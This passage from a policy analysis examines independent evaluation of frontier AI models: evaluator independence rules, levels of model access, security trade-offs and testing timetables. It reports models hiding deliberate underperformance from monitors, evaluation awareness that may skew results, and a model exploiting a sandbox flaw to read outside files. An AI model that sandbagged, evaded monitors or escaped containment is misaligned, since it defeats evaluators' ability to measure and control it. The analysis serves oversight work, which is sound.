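The letter is stricter than the Code in two ways. It bars ownership by any frontier company, so it would exclude an evaluator owned by a competitor of the company under test. It also rules out significant side business, such as a consulting contract, even if the evaluator could stay in business without it.

Bak-Coleman's criticism is mainly of the forum's longer standard, AEF-1. AEF-1 covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Scientific journals commonly ask about earlier ties too. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

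Bak-Coleman gives two examples from actual evaluations. When the research organisation METR assessed Anthropic before the company's planned stock market listing, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist accurately recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR evidently thought readers should know about them, even though the checklist had no item for them. In the other case, a former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report evaluating OpenAI, but the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

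Neither example shows that anyone changed a finding. People who understand frontier models well have often worked for the companies that build them, so a ban on all past ties would exclude much of the available expertise. AEF-1 could instead require evaluators to disclose recent jobs and pending offers, without disqualifying anyone.

Ties to competitors can also compromise an evaluator's independence. A harsh report on one developer can benefit another, so a rule that covers only pressure to be lenient is incomplete. OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not automatically bar the arrangement. The Code's definition would not bar it either,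 because it covers only Goodfire's dependence on OpenAI.

### Can a government institute do the Code's test?

The Code does not specify whether government institutes count as independent evaluators. They do well on its main criterion because taxpayers fund them and developers have no role in managing them. Like every other evaluator, the UK institute and the US centre rely on developers for access to unreleased models.

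Some of the Code's wording fits government testers poorly. It refers to signatories who "fail to appoint" evaluators, but a company doesn't normally appoint a government agency. It also requires contractual safeguards, and the UK government's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding. A short contract for each evaluation could meet that requirement.

Other passages of the Code mention governments without settling the question. Companies must describe how input from governments and other outsiders affects their decisions about a model, "other than as the result of independent external evaluations". This could mean that government input is separate from independent evaluations, or that it sometimes comes through them. Companies must also consider risk information from bodies such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed them for that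 purpose. The rule on outside evaluators, however, does not name government institutes, and the first draft's mention of the AI Office as a possible tester was dropped.

The better reading is that a test by the UK institute or the US centre can count. The definition is meant to keep the developer from controlling the result, and a government institute meets that aim at least as well as a firm working for a fee. But the test would count only for the risks it covered, and only if it met the Code's standards for rigour.

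### What the AI Office has said so far

The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It invited experts to help in June 2026 and held a workshop on 15 July, where participants from 19 organisations suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the resulting report, published on 21 October, as the AI Office's current views, which may change.

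The Commission's summary calls for evaluators who are free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational "influence". This may be stricter than the Code's term, "dependence", because a fee worth 5% of an evaluator's revenue might give the provider some influence without making the evaluator dependent on it. The summary doesn't mention government institutes, so a signatory that wants to rely on one would be wise to ask the AI Office first.

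The scoring system is for evaluators that developers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the experts the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf, because the AI Act sets separate requirements for them.

More guidance may follow. In a second call for participants, on 27 November, the European Commission announced a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, who get access much like an employee's over a long period. The workshop may cover extra safeguards for their independence, such as cooling-off periods and rotation of individual evaluators, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade evaluators publicly. While the Code was still in draft, the think tank interface proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators for competence and independence, so that developers would not have to judge for themselves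 whether the evaluators they chose were independent.

### Seoul and the state laws

The Seoul commitments expressly allow testing by home governments and by bodies those governments choose. The US centre clearly qualifies as part of an American company's home government. In the text reproduced by AGORA, only third-party evaluators have to be independent, and the commitments don't define "independent". A government could therefore choose a tester with close ties to the developer.

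SB 53 defines terms such as "affiliate", "deploy" and "large frontier developer", but not "third-party evaluator". In ordinary language a third party is just someone else, so a developer could arguably use the term for a firm that earned all its income from that developer, even though the firm would fail the Code's definition. New York's law adopted much of California's wording, so the same uncertainty probably exists there.

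| Evaluator | The Code | Seoul commitments | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that earns 5% of its income from the developer | Probably independent | Probably independent; no definition | Probably a third party |
| Firm that earns 70% of its income from the developer | Probably not independent | Unclear | Arguably a third party |
| Non-profit with free credits for the test only | Independent if it has no other ties | Probably independent | Probably a third party |
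| UK institute testing an American model | Probably, but unconfirmed | Yes, if independent or approved by the US government | Probably a third party |
| US centre testing an American model | Probably, but unconfirmed | Yes, as part of the home government | Probably a third party |

The missing definition does limited harm as long as the states only require disclosure, since readers can look up an evaluator's ties. It would matter more if California required outside audits. Lawmakers there are interested in doing so but are still learning about the evaluators who would conduct them, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

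### Government or private testers

Supporters of government testing argue first that governments hold secret information that testers may need. Judging whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, may require knowing which details are missing from public sources. Government testers also don't need developers' fees, so they don't risk losing business. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. That request doesn't make the centre dependent on OpenAI, but such a small agency has reason to be grateful for the company's help.

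The case for private testers is that they are removed from politics and free to publish. A president can replace the head of an agency but not the head of a non-profit. Signers of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want evaluators to be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had. They also want several organisations with different expertise to evaluate each company, and to be free to explain where their conclusions differ. A single government institute can't offer that variety. But private evaluators are free to publish only if their contracts protect that freedom, and a developer can look for a more accommodating evaluator next time.

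The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Developers would fund the system through fees but no longer choose their own auditors, so auditors would have less reason to please them. Because participation in the fee system would be voluntary, the companies that most need scrutiny could stay out.

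The proposal relies on private auditors partly because of an expectation that federal agencies will become less neutral, and it cites two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of a regulatory commission. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse, so political pressure could still reach the auditors through accreditation and assignments. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

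### The US centre and the White House

The worry about politics became concrete in October 2026, with a reported plan to move three of the US centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, said they would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce Department official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

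A White House official told The Information that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

The Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, was about informal reporting to a White House office. Its two sources, both former officials, spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre began having trouble keeping a permanent director in April, when the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director while keeping his own job. By then the centre had stopped publishing its research.

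Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and that he would ensure that America continued to lead in the technology.

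These reports show a change in who directs the centre, but they don't show that anyone altered a test result. The centre was never independent of the president, since the Commerce Secretary sits in his cabinet, but the new arrangement removes a layer between the testers and officials who also want American AI companies to succeed.

None of this would disqualify the centre under the Code, because the definition excludes only evaluators that depend on the developer. But pressure from a government that favoured the developer could make an evaluation just as lenient. The AI Office could account for such pressure in its scoring system, but it would then have to judge the independence of another government's agency.

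### Setting the standard and applying it

A related dispute concerns the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than the US centre. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. Models above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers to submit them for review before release.

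The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no qualified technical expert outside the process can catch mistakes. A director who chose a bad threshold would apply it to every model, and secrecy would keep other experts from noticing.

The Federation's remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation concedes that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

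This would add a second technical opinion, but not full independence. The research centres would be independent of the developers in the Code's sense, but they depend financially on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, the agency they would be checking.

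## How deep the access to the model goes

Even a fully independent evaluator can miss a dangerous ability if the developer gives it too little access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds some internal data and limited retraining. White-box access lets the tester inspect and change the whole network, including the numbers inside it.

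### From ordinary queries to the network's internals

A tester with a customer's account tests the product, including its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this frustrated several independent organisations in June 2026 when they tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Fable 5 refused some of their prompts and passed others to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering.

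Fable 5.1 also passes requests that its filters flag to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the filters fired consistently on every cyber capability test, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. An outsider with ordinary access would learn how dangerous the product is while its safeguards hold, but not what the underlying model could do without them.

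To find that out, a tester needs a version with fewer safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs, called filters, that block harmful requests or answers, and a developer can switch them off for a tester. Others are trained into the model, so the developer has to supply a helpful-only version that never had that training. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) as Fable 5.1, shows how much capability filters can block. With safeguards off, it reached an average of 11.8 out of 16 milestones on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

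When a model fails a test, the answer alone may not show whether it lacked the ability, declined to help or did badly on purpose. The chain of thought can help testers tell these apart. If a model gives a vague reply to a question about growing a virus, but its reasoning contains the correct procedure followed by a decision to withhold it, the tester knows the model has the ability.

Visible reasoning is becoming less dependable, though, so an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that a model did its best. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform deliberately in tests without being caught. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at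 controlling what appears in their reasoning.

At the next level, testers get the model's raw output scores. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Without these numbers, a tester has to estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who tries 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with the scores can calculate the answer's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

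This matters because an attacker can automate thousands of attempts. But the shortcut works best for short, fixed answers, such as multiple-choice answers. There are many ways to word dangerous advice, and a model that reasons first may reach a different conclusion each time, so the tester still has to sample many chains of thought.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. Safety training may suppress an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning can bring it back. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, has let customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o. A tester who could only query the standard version could not have measured what the model might be able to do after a customer fine-tuned it.

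At the deepest level, testers work with the network itself, including its activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt, and gradients show how small changes to the numbers inside the network would affect the output. With these, a tester can look for things that the model never writes down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched the internals of Mythos 5.2 for this suspicion. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

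cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An outside tester with white-box access could investigate by suppressing the activations associated with being tested and running the same scenarios again. A tester who sees only text can't do this, and can't check the 43% figure either.

White-box methods have worked well on models whose weights are public, but as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried them on a closed model. A developer can run these experiments on its own servers, so testers don't necessarily need a copy of the weights.

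### What testers need besides the model

Some risks depend on how a company uses and monitors its model. Testers can't learn this by querying the model, but they can learn it from documents. METR (2025) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR also received a critical draft review by an internal Anthropic team and unredacted sample data from earlier tests. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

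Information about training data helps testers interpret a low score. If the developer removed virology papers from the training data, a low virology score probably reflects a lack of knowledge, though a user might fix that by giving the model the papers. If the papers were in the data, testers should suspect a refusal or sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier company had given evaluators more than general information about training data, such as which topics it included or left out.

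The developer's past test results let an outside evaluator see where its own findings conflict with the developer's. A company can share these results in full or offer much less. In one evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR got only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and could not examine those results itself.

Evaluators also need computing power. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An evaluator that ran 200 long tasks five times each, using 4 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens per attempt, would pay $40 per attempt and $40,000 in total. If a faulty tool made the model fail half of the tasks, the evaluator would have to find the fault and pay for those runs again. Without engineering help from the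 developer, the evaluator might miss the fault and report that the model was less capable than it was.

### What Appendix 3.4 requires

Samwald and colleagues wrote Appendix 3.4 of the Code for every team that evaluates a signatory's models, including its own staff. Appendix 3.5 extends it to independent external evaluators. The signatory must provide four things:

- adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate," its activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and other technical details, and the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists";
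- information, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method;
- enough time, for which the Code's benchmark is at least 20 business days in most cases;
- adequate computing budgets, staffing and engineering support, including help to find bugs or refusals that lower the model's scores artificially.

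The EU Code's list of what evaluators could be given covers almost every kind of access to a model. It leaves out the weights and fine-tuning, though Appendix 3.2 includes fine-tuning among the techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. How much of the list a particular evaluator gets depends on how "adequate" and "as appropriate" are interpreted.

To be adequate, access must be sufficient for evaluations that comply with Appendix 3, which requires scientific rigour and at least state-of-the-art techniques to guard against missed abilities and deliberate underperformance. Evaluations must also match the skills of the people who might misuse the model. If criminals could fine-tune a model through a public service, an evaluator who couldn't fine-tune it would fall short of that standard. An evaluator testing a model like GPT-6 Astra could also argue for access to the model's activations,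 because OpenAI's tests showed that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance.

"As appropriate" leaves more room for disagreement, but there are good reasons for access to vary with the risk. A cyberattack in a test either works or fails, so a helpful-only version of the model and good tools may be enough unless the tester suspects sandbagging. Loss of control is harder to study from outputs. The tester wants to know how the model would behave if it did not detect that it was being watched, and its internals may be the best evidence of whether it has. A signatory that offered only prompts and answers for both risks could defend that choice much more easily for the cyber test.

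It is also unclear how far "as appropriate" extends. It certainly qualifies access to activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards comes later in the same sentence, and may be either qualified in the same way or compulsory. Charnock and colleagues give a good reason to expect signatories to provide this version in practice. The Code requires them to give it, with its chains of thought, to some outside evaluators after a model's release, and providing it before release should create similar costs and security risks. However, the words "if it exists" mean that a company doesn't have to train a helpful-only version for the purpose.

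Signatories can also limit access for security reasons. When deciding how much heightened access is adequate, a signatory must consider the risks to the model's security and put appropriate security measures in place for the evaluation. The duty to add security measures suggests that a company should try to make deep access safe before refusing it, but the Code doesn't say so explicitly. A rule in Appendix 4.4 on protecting the model's parameters from insiders also applies to evaluators' access.

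These provisions of the EU Code can conflict. Appendix 4.3 suggests limiting the rate of a model's output to make its parameters harder to steal, while Appendix 3.2 suggests adjusting rate limits so that evaluators can bring out the model's full abilities. A developer could reconcile the two by giving evaluators a separate connection with a higher limit and closer monitoring for theft. The signatory first decides whether this is worth the effort, but the AI Office may later disagree.

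### Proposed access levels

The Code has three standards for what is appropriate: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues try to make this wording more definite by matching each standard to an access level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, versions from different stages of training, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assurances about internal results, details of safeguards | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
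| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, probabilities of output tokens, control over how the model picks tokens, and filters' responses | AL1 plus tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, logits, more flexible fine-tuning and full access to filters | AL2 plus the contents of datasets, and full internal reports and transcripts | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

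AL1 is called "black-box" access, but it gives evaluators much more than an ordinary account with the filters on.

The Code's opening recitals suggest that AL2 should be the usual level for a new flagship. They say appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach of frontier companies today, and note that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance. Some of the minor updates for which they suggest AL1 will pass the similarly-safe test and need no outside evaluation. This strengthens the case for AL2, because the models that do need one tend to be those for which AL1 is too shallow.

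One weakness of the scheme is that it defines good practice largely by what companies have already done, so if developers give evaluators little access, little access remains best practice. Much of the evidence for AL2 as the state of the art is also quite old. The paper cites companies' offers of fine-tuning, token probabilities and sampling controls from 2022 and 2023. It acknowledges that it relied on public information about access and that others may read the Code differently. The AI Office could avoid the circularity by basing the access required on the question an evaluation has to answer.

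### The institutes' agreements and the other regimes

The Seoul commitments and the California and New York laws don't specify how deep an outside evaluator's access to a model must be, so a developer could give an outside firm an ordinary customer account and truthfully report that a third party had tested its model.

NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards under their agreements with the US centre. This is deeper access than customers get, but frequent practice doesn't show that the centre can insist on it. NIST's announcement doesn't mention chains of thought, logits, fine-tuning or activations.

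The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where government experts can use questions too secret for a developer's ordinary servers. The Code doesn't provide for classified testing. Experts from across government can join the centre's evaluations, and an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, regularly gives feedback.

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At least some of its work has used unreleased versions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The four included a pre-release snapshot of a Claude model.

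The institute can't count on such access for every model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to it for pre-release testing but gave access to similar US organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute was among the testers of the next version, according to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

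### What evaluators received in practice

The US and UK institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. By September 2025, both developers were describing more extensive cooperation on safeguards. Charnock and colleagues summarise what the developers gave the institutes. Later evidence comes from Anthropic's system card, SC Media and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

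| Evaluator | Model | What the evaluator received | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre and UK institute, 2025 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards | Several versions of safety filters, their scores, design details and known weaknesses | More accurate identification of weaknesses in the safeguards | Charnock and colleagues |
| Apollo Research, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, before release | Less than a week of access | Low rates of deception, but possibly because the model recognised the tests | Charnock and colleagues |
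| UK institute, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | No chance to test the final safeguards properly | Could not verify that the final safeguards worked | Transformer |
| UK institute, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, launch version | The final safeguards | Found ways around some of the cyber safeguards | SC Media |
| METR, September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Queries with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, a staff interview and one undisclosed source | Stronger than public models, but probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks | Anthropic |

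The two UK tests of 2026 show that the version tested matters as much as the level of access. The institute found a problem with GPT-5.5 that OpenAI said it had fixed, but the institute couldn't properly check the final configuration. OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed the fix. For Fable 5, the institute tested the safeguards about to be released to the public, so its findings applied directly to the release.

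METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and ran a few tests of its own. Its agreement with Anthropic's conclusions is therefore less independent than it looks, though METR disclosed its sources. METR also said it had not set out to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's risk thresholds.

One of METR's tests also shows the value of training information. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition in AI research and development. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models specifically for similar tasks. If so, the score may exaggerate Mythos 5.1's general research ability. Detailed information about the training could have helped METR judge whether this had happened, but the card doesn't list any among the materials METR received.

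Anthropic says it engages external evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it complies with the Code and California's law. They test versions of the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and their findings contribute to Anthropic's launch decisions. This is a fairly direct public sign of a signatory following Appendix 3.5. The evaluators' access includes the helpful-only access that the Code mentions, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. Its own researchers analysed the model's activations, and the card reports no outside work on them.

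### The security objection

Developers worry that deeper access makes it easier to steal or misuse a model. While the Code was in draft, industry lobbyists objected that its terms for outsiders went far beyond the usual practice of giving selected assessors access under strict conditions. The risk varies with the level of access, so a reason that justifies withholding the weights may not justify withholding the chain of thought.

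A helpful-only version of the model could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Leaked details of how testers got around a filter could help criminals. Evaluators who work for several developers might carry technical knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally.

Testers can use simple linear algebra to work out trade secrets from a model's output probabilities. Suppose a model represents its state at each step with 5,000 numbers and uses them to compute logits for 100,000 possible tokens. Each list of 100,000 logits is then a combination of only 5,000 underlying patterns. After collecting somewhat more than 5,000 such lists, a tester can find the network's width by counting the independent patterns. The width is commercially sensitive, but knowing it is far from having a copy of the model. With activations and gradients, a tester could reconstruct more, possibly including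 some of the weights.

Charnock and colleagues think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably make these risks manageable. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run approved operations through a controlled connection. It can also set accounts to expire automatically, give each evaluator only the access a test requires and log what each one does. For the most sensitive work, evaluators can read documents in a supervised room at the company's offices. Firms in other industries already accept inspections on similar terms. These safeguards take staff time, which is a burden for a company close to a release, but a dedicated contact person and standard terms would reduce it.

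These replies are persuasive up to AL2. Many of a developer's own employees already need access to sensitive versions of the model, so a few vetted evaluators using a monitored connection should add little risk. The case is weaker for white-box access because nobody has shown that it works for outsiders on a closed frontier model. Secure enclaves, which let parties compute on sensitive data without showing it to each other, may eventually help, but for now they require everyone to be online at the same time and are too inefficient for very large computations.

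A company that supervises every test can also learn the questions and train its next model to do well on them. The Code therefore bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. But a security team may want those records to detect theft or misuse. One compromise would be to log who connected, when, and how much data left the server, but not the content of the tests. These logs would reveal someone copying large amounts of data, but might not reveal an evaluator who misused a helpful-only version with a few prompts.

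Evaluators must also protect their own systems. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. An evaluator that tests a version with fewer safeguards may still need stronger containment than one that tests the public product, which makes deep access more expensive and favours evaluators with well-funded security teams.

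## When testing happens and how long it lasts

Outside evaluators need time to test a model, and the developer needs time to act on what they find. The developer can delay the release if evaluators find a serious flaw a month before launch, but by a month after launch criminals may already have found it too. The Code requires outside tests to finish before a model goes on the EU market and suggests how long they should take. A US executive order sets a maximum length for the government's early access to some models, and the other regimes don't specify a length.

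### The Code's timetable

A signatory completes a full risk assessment before release. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code (Samwald et al.), it must do another later if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such grounds include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget for each answer, a serious incident and much better test methods.

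The deadline for the new assessment depends on what prompted it. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish reassessing it before releasing the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Suppose a company releases a model in March and plans to let it work ten times as long on each task from June. If the longer runs would make the model materially better at hacking, the company must finish the reassessment before making the change. It can reuse any March results that the change doesn't affect.

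A company must also update the Model Reports for its most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. This could bring outside evaluators back twice a year. But the company can skip an update if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed since the last report, so a model that its developer hasn't modified will usually be exempt. The company can also skip it if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the existing model is similarly safe or safer for every risk.

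The Code describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and test methods. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing bugs, running them and analysing the results. The figure is an example, so a company that allowed ten days would not automatically breach the Code, though it would need a good explanation. Twenty days can be too few for some tests, such as a study of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, which requires recruiting the novices and giving them time to do the work.

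It is unclear whether evaluators must have the model itself for all 20 days. An evaluator might spend ten days adapting tests on an older model and ten days running them on the new one, so only half of the 20 days could reveal anything about the new model. The AI Office should probably count from the day access starts working, because problems with a new model often appear only once people start using it. Separate teams can test for different risks at the same time, so testing for four risks need not take 80 days.

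Signatories run the lighter checks during development, which don't require outside evaluators, at trigger points they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, or a widening of access, such as opening the model to all staff.

### A calendar for a release on 1 March 2027

Suppose a signatory plans to place a new model on the EU market on Monday 1 March 2027 and to deploy it in California and New York on the same day. The table gives the latest date for each step, ignoring public holidays and assuming that the signatory follows both of the Code's 20-day examples.

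| Latest date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Open a public call for evaluators | The Code's example of a call lasting 20 business days |
| 1 February | Outside evaluators start work | The Code's example of a 20-business-day test |
| 15 February | Confirm the safety framework | Two weeks before the model goes on the market |
| 22 February | Give the AI Office access to the framework | Five business days after confirmation |
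| 26 February | Evaluators finish | Last business day before release |
| 1 March | Give the AI Office the Model Report and publish the state transparency reports | Due by the time of release or deployment |
| 22 March | Give the AI Office the full Model Report, if it has accepted a delay | 15 business days after release |

The framework may be due sooner. A developer must notify the Commission when its model meets the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk, and the Code requires it to confirm its framework within four weeks of doing so. If the developer sent the notification on 4 January, the framework would be due on 1 February. A developer with an earlier model on the market will normally have a framework already and need only update it.

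The company can use the 22 March date only if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but the company can send the detailed test results later. The AI Office might therefore not see the outside evaluators' findings until three weeks after the public began using the model.

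This calendar is too tight in practice, because it leaves one weekend to choose the evaluators and another to act on their findings. If the company allowed two weeks for contracts and accounts and two more to study the results, it would have to open the call on 7 December 2026. Even that would be too late if anyone found a risk serious enough to require new safeguards and another assessment.

Starting early also has a drawback. The developer may still be training the model to refuse requests or adjusting its filters, in which case the evaluators test a version that customers will never use. The UK institute had the opposite problem with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when it could not properly test the final safeguards. A sensible schedule would have evaluators measure the model's abilities on a nearly finished version and leave several days at the end to test the final safeguards.

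### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave US federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer whose model crosses a classified threshold would be able to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

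The 30 days therefore end when partners receive the model, which may be well before the public release. If partners received a model on 1 March 2027 and the public on 1 April, the government's access would start on 30 January at the earliest. The period is slightly longer than the Code's 20 business days (28 calendar days). But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still be within the limit.

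An earlier draft included a 90-day review. Trump rejected that draft on 21 May out of concern that it would weaken America's lead in AI, according to The Next Web. The Next Web describes the review as mandatory, but other accounts describe it as voluntary.

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the agencies had met their deadline and that the tests cover models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops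 developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, such as advanced Chinese ones.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days start, what would justify extending them, or what happens when they end. She accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She proposes a fixed maximum length for the review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

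Such a rule would protect developers from open-ended delay, but it could also reward poor cooperation. A developer that took two weeks to fix a faulty connection would use up almost half of the review. The government could largely prevent this by starting the review period only when its testers have working access.

Observers also disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The order expressly rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this was an implicit threat to every other developer. Soon afterwards, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both events are good evidence that officials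 can influence release dates without a formal licensing power, but weaker evidence about the 30-day review itself, because they happened before the agencies had finished the framework.

### Seoul, the testing agreements and the state laws

The Seoul companies promised to assess their models' risks "before deploying" them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. This covers more of a model's development than a deadline at release would, but the promise is for risk assessment in general, which a company can do in-house.

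The US centre's agreements provide for testing before and after release. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the UK institute has typically tested models before public release. The announcements of these agreements give no minimum length for a test, so the length of each test depends on what the developer and the institute can arrange.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, but they set no deadline for testing. An outside evaluation could finish months before deployment or still be under way at that point, provided that the developer describes it accurately.

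SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. A developer can therefore give testers early access without having to publish its report. A preview for selected customers probably does count as deployment, because those customers receive the model to use it.

| Regime | When testing happens | Length of test |
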